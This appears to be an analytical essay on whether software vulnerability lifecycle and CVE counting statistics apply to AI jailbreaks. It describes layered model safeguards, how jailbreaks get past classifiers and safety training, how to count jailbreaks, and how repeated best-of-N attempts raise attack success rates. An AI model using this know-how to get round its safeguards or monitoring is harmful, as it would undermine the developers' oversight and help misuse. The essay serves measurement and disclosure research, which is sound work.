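# Why software vulnerability lifecycle statistics may not transfer to AI jailbreaks

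## Software vulnerability lifecycles and jailbreaks: the basic ideas

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break the program's security policy, for instance by running their own commands on somebody else's web server. Security researchers date a few events in the flaw's history, from the day it entered the code to the day the last affected machine was repaired. They call this history the vulnerability lifecycle, and they use the intervals between the dates to estimate how long attackers could exploit the flaw. A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to give help its developer tries to withhold, such as the code for a cyberattack. As with vulnerabilities, outsiders find jailbreaks, some report them and others keep them secret, and the developer then hurries to fix the problem. Whether lifecycle calculations also work for jailbreaks depends on the assumptions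 behind those calculations.

### The five dates

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest current version of the lifecycle. It has five dates: when the flaw is introduced into a product, when some party discovers it, when it is publicly disclosed, when a fix is released, and when every affected machine (or "host") has that fix.

Between a flaw's introduction and its discovery, nobody knows it exists. From discovery to disclosure, at least one person knows, and the risk depends on that person's intentions. After disclosure, anyone can know, and users have little protection until a fix arrives. Once the fix is out, each machine remains at risk until its owner installs it. Any of these phases can be skipped. If a researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor can publish the flaw and the fix together, and a vendor who patches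 silently may never disclose the flaw.

The period between a patch's release and its installation by owners can be the most dangerous, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. WordPress, the website software, released an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, and attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

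PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, is a good case to follow from start to finish. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) reports that PHP runs some 70% of websites and that the flaws had been in it for more than a decade. In one of them, CVE-2026-109618 (CVE numbers are the standard public labels for vulnerabilities), a request that hit the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker without a password could use this to run code of their choosing on one common kind of server with default settings.

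The oldest affected version in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) is PHP 5.4.0, which came out in March 2012, so the introduction dates from then or slightly earlier. Discovery is harder to date. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) puts the first signs in 2024, when a core developer noticed the memory problem while fixing something else. The security team suspected that an attack might exist but found no way to carry one out. Work on a fix then stalled because every candidate had drawbacks and the team decided by consensus. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Public disclosure happened by accident at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the identifiers of the two flaws began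 to circulate online. The fix came out on 21 October.

The flaw was in the code for about twelve years before anyone noticed it. It was then known but not public for either about two years or 70 days, depending on which event counts as finding it. The gap between disclosure and fix was about a day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, three days before the leak made it public. The fifth date has not arrived. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and the project had to patch again in November because the first fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

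### Where the model came from and what people use it for

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) divided a vulnerability's life into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting means that someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. Death means that the number of machines still open to the attack has become insignificant. Using incident files from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of attacks, they selected the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents and plotted confirmed intrusions against the dated events in each one's history.

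One of the three was a flaw in phf, a small program bundled with web servers. Jennifer Myers published the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections appeared within weeks. The first known script to exploit it appeared in June. Intrusions did not rise sharply until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998. In all three cases a patch existed at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh concluded that prompt patching could have prevented nearly all of them. Three cases chosen for their high counts cannot represent vulnerabilities in general, and the files contained only what victims chose to report. But the method was new and useful because it dated the events in each case and showed when in that sequence the damage occurred.

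The same group then tried to turn the dates into a forecast. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that one formula fitted all three cases:

*C* = *I* + *S*√*M*

Here *C* is the cumulative count of reported incidents, *M* is the time since exploitation began, and *I* and *S* are constants fitted to each case. The count grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Ignoring *I*, it doubles when the elapsed time quadruples. A defender with a few months of reports could in principle use the formula to predict later counts.

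The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the phrase "window of exposure", also in 2000. In the passage that Linux Today excerpted, the window lasts "until the vulnerability is patched, and that patch is installed". In 2006, Stefan Frei and colleagues measured the dates of discovery, disclosure, exploits (working attack code) and patches at scale. They later used about 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed over a decade to quantify a systematic gap between when exploits and patches became available. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy review this work in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026).

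The time between a vendor learning of a flaw and releasing a patch shows how quickly the vendor responds, and the time from patch to installation shows how quickly the organisation running the software updates it. The time from first attack to disclosure shows how long attackers can work unseen. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million machines and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude.

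Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how long a flaw stays in the code, from the change that introduced it to the change that repaired it. For 5,914 CVE entries in 11 open-source projects, the average was about four years, with roughly two for the browser Chromium and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes approximately follow an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's age has no bearing on how much longer it will last. With a four-year average, about 78% of the flaws present today would still be there in a year, and half would be gone in about 2.8 years. The estimate covers only flaws that someone eventually found and fixed. Figures like these help a project decide how long to support a stable version, or judge whether its code is getting safer.

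### How often anyone knows the dates

All this assumes that the dates are recorded somewhere. On 3 November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, took all 3,758 vulnerabilities in their database with evidence of exploitation and looked for a dated, machine-readable record of each event.

| Event | PHP2Shell (memory flaw) | Share of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities with a dated record |
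|---|---|---|
| Introduced | about March 2012 | not available |
| Found | 2024 or 11 August 2026 | 9.6% |
| Publicly disclosed | 20 October 2026 | 98.1% |
| Fix available | 21 October 2026 | 15.7% |
| All hosts patched | not reached | not public |

Even the 9.6% overstates how much is known about discovery. All but one of those dates came from Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, and they record when Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than half are later than the public disclosure. The count of dated patches, in contrast, understates how many fixes exist, because many fixes have no recorded date. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities with no dated patch have a public reference that someone tagged as a patch. No entry had a date for the first report to the vendor.

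Small choices about the data also changed the results substantially. In a first run, 40% of the exploitation dates actually recorded the publication of attack code rather than exploitation. After the correction, the median delay from exploitation to patch, among vulnerabilities patched after exploitation, fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. The final figure was 7.6 days, based on 59 vulnerabilities.

Software vulnerabilities have a well-defined lifecycle, but dates are often missing from it, mostly because nobody recorded them. Each of those 3,758 flaws entered the code at some point, and Alexopoulos and colleagues could recover such dates, at least on average, from the change histories of open-source projects.

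### What a jailbreak has to get past

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and commercial models have several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company released in June 2026. In a follow-up post, Anthropic lists four layers: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

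Access controls determine who may use which model. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. In one recent design by Anthropic, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so it cannot stop the first harmful answer but may reveal a person who keeps asking. An attacker with an ordinary account must therefore get the model to comply, get the exchange past the classifiers, and avoid being noticed afterwards.

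Jailbreaks vary widely in how much harmful behaviour they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request through that would otherwise fall in this buffer, and it has little consequence. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can move between tasks without finding a new jailbreak for each one. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, and the company classed every jailbreak reported by then as minor.

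### Why anyone would borrow the statistics

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in its own models. It hopes that it and its partners will find the major ones first and fix them before malicious actors can use them. Whether they succeed depends on how long it takes to find, fix and exploit a jailbreak, and security researchers measure the same kinds of intervals for software vulnerabilities. In a footnote, Anthropic says that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, but that these are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

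Developers and governments deciding whether a model should be released or stay on the market want to know how much risk of misuse remains despite its safeguards. They may have to decide quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government put the model under export controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for every user until 1 July. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was or to estimate how many similar findings to expect.

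Lifecycle statistics seem to offer a way to estimate the risk from jailbreaks. Suppose that attackers obtain an average of *r* new universal jailbreaks for a model per year, and that each works for an average of *d* years before the developer closes it. In the long run, an average of *r* × *d* are open at any moment. If the discoveries arrive independently and at random, the share of time with at least one open is 1 − *e*^(−*rd*). With invented figures of four jailbreaks a year, each lasting a tenth of a year, attackers would have a working one about 33% of the time. Multiplying that share by the number of people trying to misuse the model and by the harm each would do gives an estimate of the remaining risk. The formula would also help a developer choose what to work on, since halving *d* reduces that share as much as halving *r*.

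For software vulnerabilities this kind of reasoning rests on five assumptions.

1. **Items can be counted.** There is a rule for saying that two reports concern one flaw or two. Alexopoulos and colleagues use the simplest available, one CVE number for one vulnerability. Without such a rule there is no rate *r*.
2. **A flaw is present or absent.** A given version of a program either has the vulnerability or does not, so its introduction and its removal each have a date.
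3. **Finding a flaw takes scarce effort.** Discovery uses up skill and time that few people have, so the closing of one hole costs attackers something and they cannot replace it at once.
4. **A fix ends the risk.** A machine with the patch is no longer open to that flaw, and the window of exposure, counted from discovery, closes when the last machine has it.
5. **Exploitation is itself a security breach.** In the scheme of Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, a system enters the "compromised" state as soon as someone successfully exploits it. The harm begins there, whatever the intruder does next.

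## What counts as one vulnerability and what counts as one jailbreak

To calculate a rate such as "four new universal jailbreaks a year", researchers need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same jailbreak. For software vulnerabilities, most researchers take their rule from the CVE list, the public catalogue of CVE numbers. The list holds about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many CNAs are software vendors cataloguing flaws in their own products.

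### How the CVE Program counts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness, or several together, that an attacker can exploit in a product to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, someone reads or alters data they shouldn't, or stops the system from working. The rules also define it more loosely, as any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, whether the policy is explicit or only implied.

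Whether a jailbreak qualifies as a vulnerability depends largely on which half of the definition one applies. A person who talks a chatbot into writing malware has not touched anyone else's data or damaged the service. They have broken the developer's policy, but it is debatable whether a policy on what a model may write is a *security* policy.

To count vulnerabilities, CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that are "independently fixable". Suppose a web shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, and its upload page accepts any file, including programs. Fixing the search box doesn't fix the upload page, so the shop has two vulnerabilities. But if the search box and an order-lookup page both pass their text to the same faulty function, repairing that function fixes both, so the two count as one vulnerability, even though an attacker could get in through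 either. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should issue a single number.

An attacker could type any of millions of strings into that search box to get the data out. Each string is an exploit, and the faulty function that lets them all work is counted as one vulnerability. A jailbreak corresponds to an exploit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks* likewise describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. Counting them the CVE way requires asking what the developer would need to change to stop each one.

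### The same jailbreak at four levels

The narrowest definition of a jailbreak is one exact prompt. A developer can block that string of text without blocking any other, so every working prompt passes the test of being independently fixable. Since anyone can make another by changing a word, the count has no upper limit.

A template is a prompt with a gap where the attacker inserts the harmful request. A developer can block most prompts made from a template by training a classifier on examples of it. The developer then has to test whether the same training also blocks a similar template that expresses the same idea in different words. The two templates count as one jailbreak only if it does, and the count may change with a later classifier. It is also hard to tell where one template ends and another begins, because people edit prompts as they pass them on.

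A technique is one level above a template. It is the idea that a group of templates share, such as wrapping the request in a story. Developers usually respond to a technique with more safety training, which changes the whole model, so training aimed at stories may also weaken quite different attacks. A CNA therefore often couldn't tell whether two techniques are independently fixable.

A weakness in training underlies all of these. The model learned to refuse from a limited set of examples, and it does not refuse reliably when a request doesn't resemble them. A fix for this weakness would end all jailbreaks, but nobody has one. Counted this way, the model has one vulnerability, which has been open since release.

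The test therefore gives a different count for each tool the developer might use. In the web shop, the code determines the count because the faulty function is in one place, and a programmer can change it and see which attacks stop working. A model has no equivalent place that developers can repair for one jailbreak without affecting the others.

Before chatbots were common, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They pointed out that security people already handle flaws at several levels of abstraction, from the settings of one machine, to a product's code, to protocols that many products follow, to algorithms. At the algorithm level, for example, CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, which computes short fingerprints of files, and applies wherever people use MD5.

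The current rules for shared specifications are similar. If there is no secure way to use the specification, the CNA must assign one CVE number to cover all affected products. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable product gets its own number. If Anthropic is right that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach, the same rule would put every jailbreak of every model under a single entry. That reading of the rules would be defensible, but it would be useless for calculating a rate.

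### What the choice does to a rate

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and attacks it with an automated tool that can produce large numbers of prompts with little effort. In March the tool finds 6,000 prompts that work. They come from 40 templates, which use five techniques, and the developer attributes all five to the same gap in training. In April the tool finds another 9,000 working prompts, from 24 new templates and one new technique.

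| What counts as one jailbreak | New in March | New in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 6,000 | 9,000 | up 50% |
| Template | 40 | 24 | down 40% |
| Technique | 5 | 1 | down 80% |
| Weakness in training | 1 | 0 | down to none |

All four rows come from the same log, but "new jailbreaks per month" rose by half or fell by four fifths depending on the row. A press officer and a critic could therefore report opposite trends, both accurately.

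The choice of what to count also distorts the exposure formula's result. The formula, 1 − *e*^(−*rd*), gave 33% for four jailbreaks a year lasting a tenth of a year each. If someone records each of the four as ten templates that start and stop working on the same days, the rate becomes 40 a year and the formula gives 98%, though nothing has changed for the attackers. The formula assumes that items arrive independently, but these templates arrive in groups of ten. Counting weaknesses in training has the opposite problem of too few items. There is only one, and it never closes, so the answer is 100% whatever the developer does.

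The useful unit is somewhere in between, where finding one jailbreak doesn't lead to the next and fixing one doesn't fix the next. This is close to what "independently fixable" means, so the CVE Program's question is useful for jailbreaks too, even if the answer keeps changing.

People who catalogue jailbreaks mostly count something like the technique as one jailbreak. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) entry *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks and lists eight AI services as affected by the first and seven by the second. A reader could count this as one, two or fifteen vulnerabilities. CVE rules would support the highest count, because products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate entries, although CERT/CC's phrase "systemic weakness" suggests a lower one. An earlier CERT/CC entry, *ChatGPT-4o contains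 security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covers a single jailbreak that an attacker can start in several ways. 0DIN, which sells a feed of jailbreak reports, groups a jailbreak's prompts and their variants into one entry, and one such entry includes test scores for seven models from five companies.

### Why vendors keep jailbreaks out of the catalogue

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never have their own CVE entries. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. In its view, a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with the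 surrounding application, which let the request through. NVIDIA compares this to an attacker emptying a database through a badly written website, where the database itself works as intended. It makes one exception, for models whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned, because the resulting weights file is a distinct thing that people can track.

The first of these questions poses a weaker challenge than it seems to. Developers train models to refuse some requests and advertise that they do, so refusal is part of a model's intended function, and a jailbreak makes that function fail. NVIDIA's paraphrase of the CVE definition also mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, omitting the wording about security policies. When one company runs both the model and the service around it, attributing the flaw to one rather than the other changes the label on the entry but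 doesn't solve the counting problem.

The second question is harder to dismiss. NVIDIA describes CVE numbers as being for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and an entry that only repeats that language models can be jailbroken would give users nothing to act on. The CVE Program's AI working group leans toward the same view. When it presented a draft guide to the CVE Board in October 2025, it stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

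Some flaws exploited through prompts do get CVE numbers. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the required human consent and run code on the machine hosting the agent. The flaw affects versions before 0.8.5, and users are advised to upgrade. It is easy to count as one vulnerability because it has an identifiable product, affected versions and a fix.

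The general rules contain another obstacle for jailbreaks, which the CVE Program reworded in August 2026. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" normally does not count as a vulnerability unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. A new virus that evades an antivirus scanner, for example, would not normally get a CVE number. A classifier that catches most harmful requests but misses some looks much like that scanner. CNAs are not allowed to reject a report merely because the product is AI, but on this reading they could reject many jailbreak reports because the classifier is inherently imperfect.

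OpenAI is a CNA, so it decides which problems in its own products get CVE numbers. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and directs reporters to separate channels. OpenAI also generally issues CVE numbers only for software it distributes, not for problems on its own servers. Since ChatGPT runs on those servers, most jailbreaks of it would probably not get CVE numbers even without the exclusion for model behaviour. CVE numbers exist largely so that other people know what to patch, and ChatGPT users have nothing to patch. The absence of jailbreaks from the CVE list is therefore poor evidence that they can't be counted.

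Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. For 96 vendors (36%), they found no way to report a flaw. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and three vendors accepted them.

The 27% that Piao and colleagues report is only three out of eleven, and vendors whose policies don't mention jailbreaks may accept them in practice. The contrast with other AI flaws is stronger evidence. When policies described a flaw by how it violates a security goal, such as by exposing another customer's data, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. Vendors seem willing to accept AI flaws that they can define by a familiar kind of damage, regardless of the attacker's method.

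Vendors gave several reasons for refusing AI reports. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such problems could not be reproduced, and two said they could not be patched. Google said jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to mitigate fully. OpenAI's reason bears most directly on the counting problem. It said that problems with model safety "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", which is close to saying that they fail the test of being independently fixable.

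### The case for a catalogue

Even so, many security people want AI flaws recorded in one place. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for standards on AI vulnerabilities within the CVE Program. Resilient Cyber wants a shared severity scale and argues that organisations need one most for problems that nobody will ever fully solve. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have backed paid programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, because such programmes have helped to make ordinary software safer.

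Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies concerned, and that AI needs the disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. They also say that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they know. This seems to contradict OpenAI flatly, probably because the two are talking about different kinds of fix. A company can often block a reported template but can't repair the underlying weakness that will make the next one possible.

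A catalogue of jailbreaks would help even if its unit of counting were imperfect. The same jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and the developers need a name for it before they can discuss it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Spring and colleagues similarly hoped in 2020 that CVE numbers might connect the researchers who publish attacks on machine learning with the people who run the systems.

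All of this supports naming jailbreaks, but counting them requires more consistent entries than naming them does. If one entry covers a whole technique and the next covers a single template, readers can still look up both, but the number of entries per month is meaningless.

People who work with the CVE list give a similar warning about software. In July 2026 more than 700 people registered for a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, summarised by the CVE Program (2026). The discussion was almost entirely about AI tools that find bugs in ordinary programs, so it offers little guidance on cataloguing flaws in models. But participants complained about growing numbers of duplicate reports, and the security researcher Jerry Gamblin reminded them that CVE is a naming system. Gamblin argued that a longer list does not by itself mean more danger, and that figures on exploitation and repair measure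 risk better than the total does.

### Software counts are conventions too

If the CVE list is only a naming system, software vulnerabilities may have no more natural a unit than jailbreaks do. The history of CVE counting gives this view considerable support. The rule that independently fixable flaws get separate CVE numbers is fairly recent. HSSEDI, a US government research institute, proposed it in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016). Until then, analysts had grouped flaws by type. If one researcher published five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product within a day, all five shared one number. Under the new rule they could get five, which would raise the count fivefold without any change in the code.

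Other counting conventions have also changed. An undated government guide, NVD's *CNAs and CVE Counting*, describes older rules that gave a separate number to each product containing the same flawed code and excluded hosted services. The current rules require one number for a flaw in shared code and have a special tag for flaws in hosted services. When a fix is incomplete, the CNA may issue a new number or keep the old one. CNAs can also merge and split entries later, and the rules explicitly leave the meaning of "independently fixable" to their judgement.

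Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) calls the test too vague to be useful and gives as examples two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data. Both flaws affected many products, and no single repair fixed either. Yet Rapid Reset has one CVE number, while CONTINUATION Flood has dozens, one for each of various affected products. A yearly total that includes both is adding up different kinds of thing, much as CERT/CC's entry could be counted as one jailbreak or fifteen.

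So the difference is one of degree, but it is large. Cases like HTTP/2 are unusual. When HSSEDI proposed to stop investigating which products share code, it expected analysts to miss about six such relationships a year, in a catalogue that was growing by thousands. There is also a limit to how finely software flaws can be divided, because each must correspond to a change that a programmer could make, regardless of the strings an attacker types. Jailbreaks have no such limit, and in the invented log above, the count for a single month ranged from one to 6,000.

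Splitting or merging entries affects rates more than average lifetimes. A rate changes in the same proportion as the count. An average lifetime, like the four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for software flaws, shifts only if the split or merged entries are unusually long-lived or short-lived.

Programmers can also settle a disagreement about whether two software flaws are really one by repairing the first and running both exploits again. An AI developer can try the same with two jailbreaks, but the repair will often only lower both success rates, which doesn't settle the question. The developer can still choose a level of description in advance, apply it every month, and keep the raw prompts so that others can recount the jailbreaks at another level. Its monthly counts would then be comparable with each other, but not with those of a developer that chose its level separately,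 or with a count of CVE entries.

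## Success as a matter of chance and of degree

Lifecycle statistics also count a flaw as either present or absent, but a jailbreak's success on a given model varies by chance and by degree. The same jailbreak, sent twice to the same model, may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. That answer may be a usable set of instructions, a vague outline, or a paragraph that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful to the attacker. Researchers usually combine both kinds of variation into one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds.

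### Repeated attempts at one request

A language model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much: near zero the model gives almost the same answer every time, and at higher values its answers vary. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of success at each attempt on one particular request, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

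1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, 90 attempts give the attacker about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack itself has not improved. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and also tested the effect of repetition on Llama 2-7B, an old open model from Meta. They sent it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default temperature of the software running the model, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

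The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers can do better or worse than it predicts. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt will do better, while one whose account the developer closes after twenty attempts never reaches the hundredth. The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that in part of their own experiment the hundred attempts on each request were identical, because neither the prompt nor the model's settings introduced any randomness. They reran everything and now recommend counting the distinct answers a test produces.

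Two jailbreak success rates are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a well-known paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but had taken the best of 392 answers for its own method and a single answer for the rival. With 392 attempts, a request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mismatch in attempts to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

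Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much elaborate jailbreaks owe their success to repeated attempts. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on Llama 2-7B, with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature and got 83%. The two judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. Both figures also overstate the danger, because many of the 160 requests labelled harmful were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

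### Requests of unequal difficulty

A developer needs a figure for a whole range of requests, and *p* differs enormously between them. A common way to describe this variation is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is below 1, many requests have a *p* close to zero and are very hard to get answered.

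To find the success rate after *N* attempts, one averages the chance of *N* failures over all the requests. The height of the Beta curve at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and the Beta function *B*(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the total area 1. Multiplying by (1 − *p*)^*N* just replaces *b* with *b* + *N*. The average chance that every attempt fails is then *B*(*a*, *b* + *N*)/*B*(*a*, *b*), so

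ASR@*N* = 1 − *B*(*a*, *b* + *N*)/*B*(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 10, the mean chance per attempt is 4.8%. The table compares this case with one in which every request has exactly that chance.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 4.8% | Chances vary, mean 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% |

A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish the two cases. After 100 attempts, at least one attempt has succeeded on nearly every request in the first case, while 30% of requests in the second have seen no success. In the second case, about a third of the requests have a chance of success below 1% per attempt, and a ninth have a chance below 0.1%. The easy requests account for most of the 4.8% average, and attempts on them succeed early. The requests that remain after 100 attempts are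 mostly hard, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped to about 0.5%. This drop matters for measuring how long a safeguard holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The first stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the second stopped 95.6%, so the second let through more than twenty times as many. Yet after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the first had failed on 12 requests and the second on 10. The second defence's failures were concentrated on a few requests that succeeded repeatedly. If they had been spread evenly, about 99 of the 100 requests would have succeeded at least once.

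### The dispute over the power law

In the last rows of the table, the share of requests still unbroken falls from 30% to 10% to 3%. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by roughly 3.2, the square root of ten. This decline follows a power law, in which the unbroken share is proportional to *N*^(−*a*) for large *N*, with *a* = 0.5 here. For a single request with a fixed 4.8% chance of success per attempt, the probability that every attempt fails declines exponentially, which is much faster. Every further 100 attempts divide that probability by about 130.

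Researchers had seen power laws in jailbreak data before they could explain them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, took the data from a 2024 study by John Hughes and colleagues, who had made repeated varied attempts at 159 harmful requests on models from several companies. Request by request, the curves were exponential, as the simple formula predicts. Only the average over requests followed a power law. The reason is that after *N* attempts nearly all requests with a chance well above 1/*N* have succeeded, so the unbroken share depends on how many requests have chances smaller than that. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of requests near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. (Their *b* plays the part of *a* in the Beta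 formula.)

One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. The attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

If the law holds, it saves a great deal of testing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits the Beta distribution to 100 attempts per request and projects the result to 1,000. To project from *n* attempts to *N*, the best version of its method multiplies the unbroken share at *n* by (*n*/*N*)^*a*. In the example above, 29.8% unbroken at 100 attempts becomes 29.8% × (1/10)^0.5, or 9.4%, at 1,000, close to the exact 9.8%. On real models, the projections were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

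Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Which of two jailbreaks is more serious may therefore depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. The fitted *a* and *b* describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, not the model alone, so a new set of requests can change them.

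The Beta method failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it on their own data, giving success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts on three models, where they had measured 67%, 22% and 15%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and one Beta curve could not represent both groups. Zhang and colleagues had added a separate group of unbreakable requests and used a cruder fitting method, so this is not quite a test of Feng and colleagues' method. The fit also gave figures for 1,000 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusion from them, because a curve that doesn't match the data it was fitted to is unreliable for larger numbers of attempts.

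Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the power law itself and proposes a trap model borrowed from the physics of glass. Each request has a barrier between the safe answer and the harmful one, each varied attempt adds a further barrier of random height, and the AI model occasionally crosses by chance. Barrier heights across requests roughly follow a bell curve, and *p* shrinks exponentially as the barrier rises. This produces fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta distribution does, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster, and no single exponent describes it.

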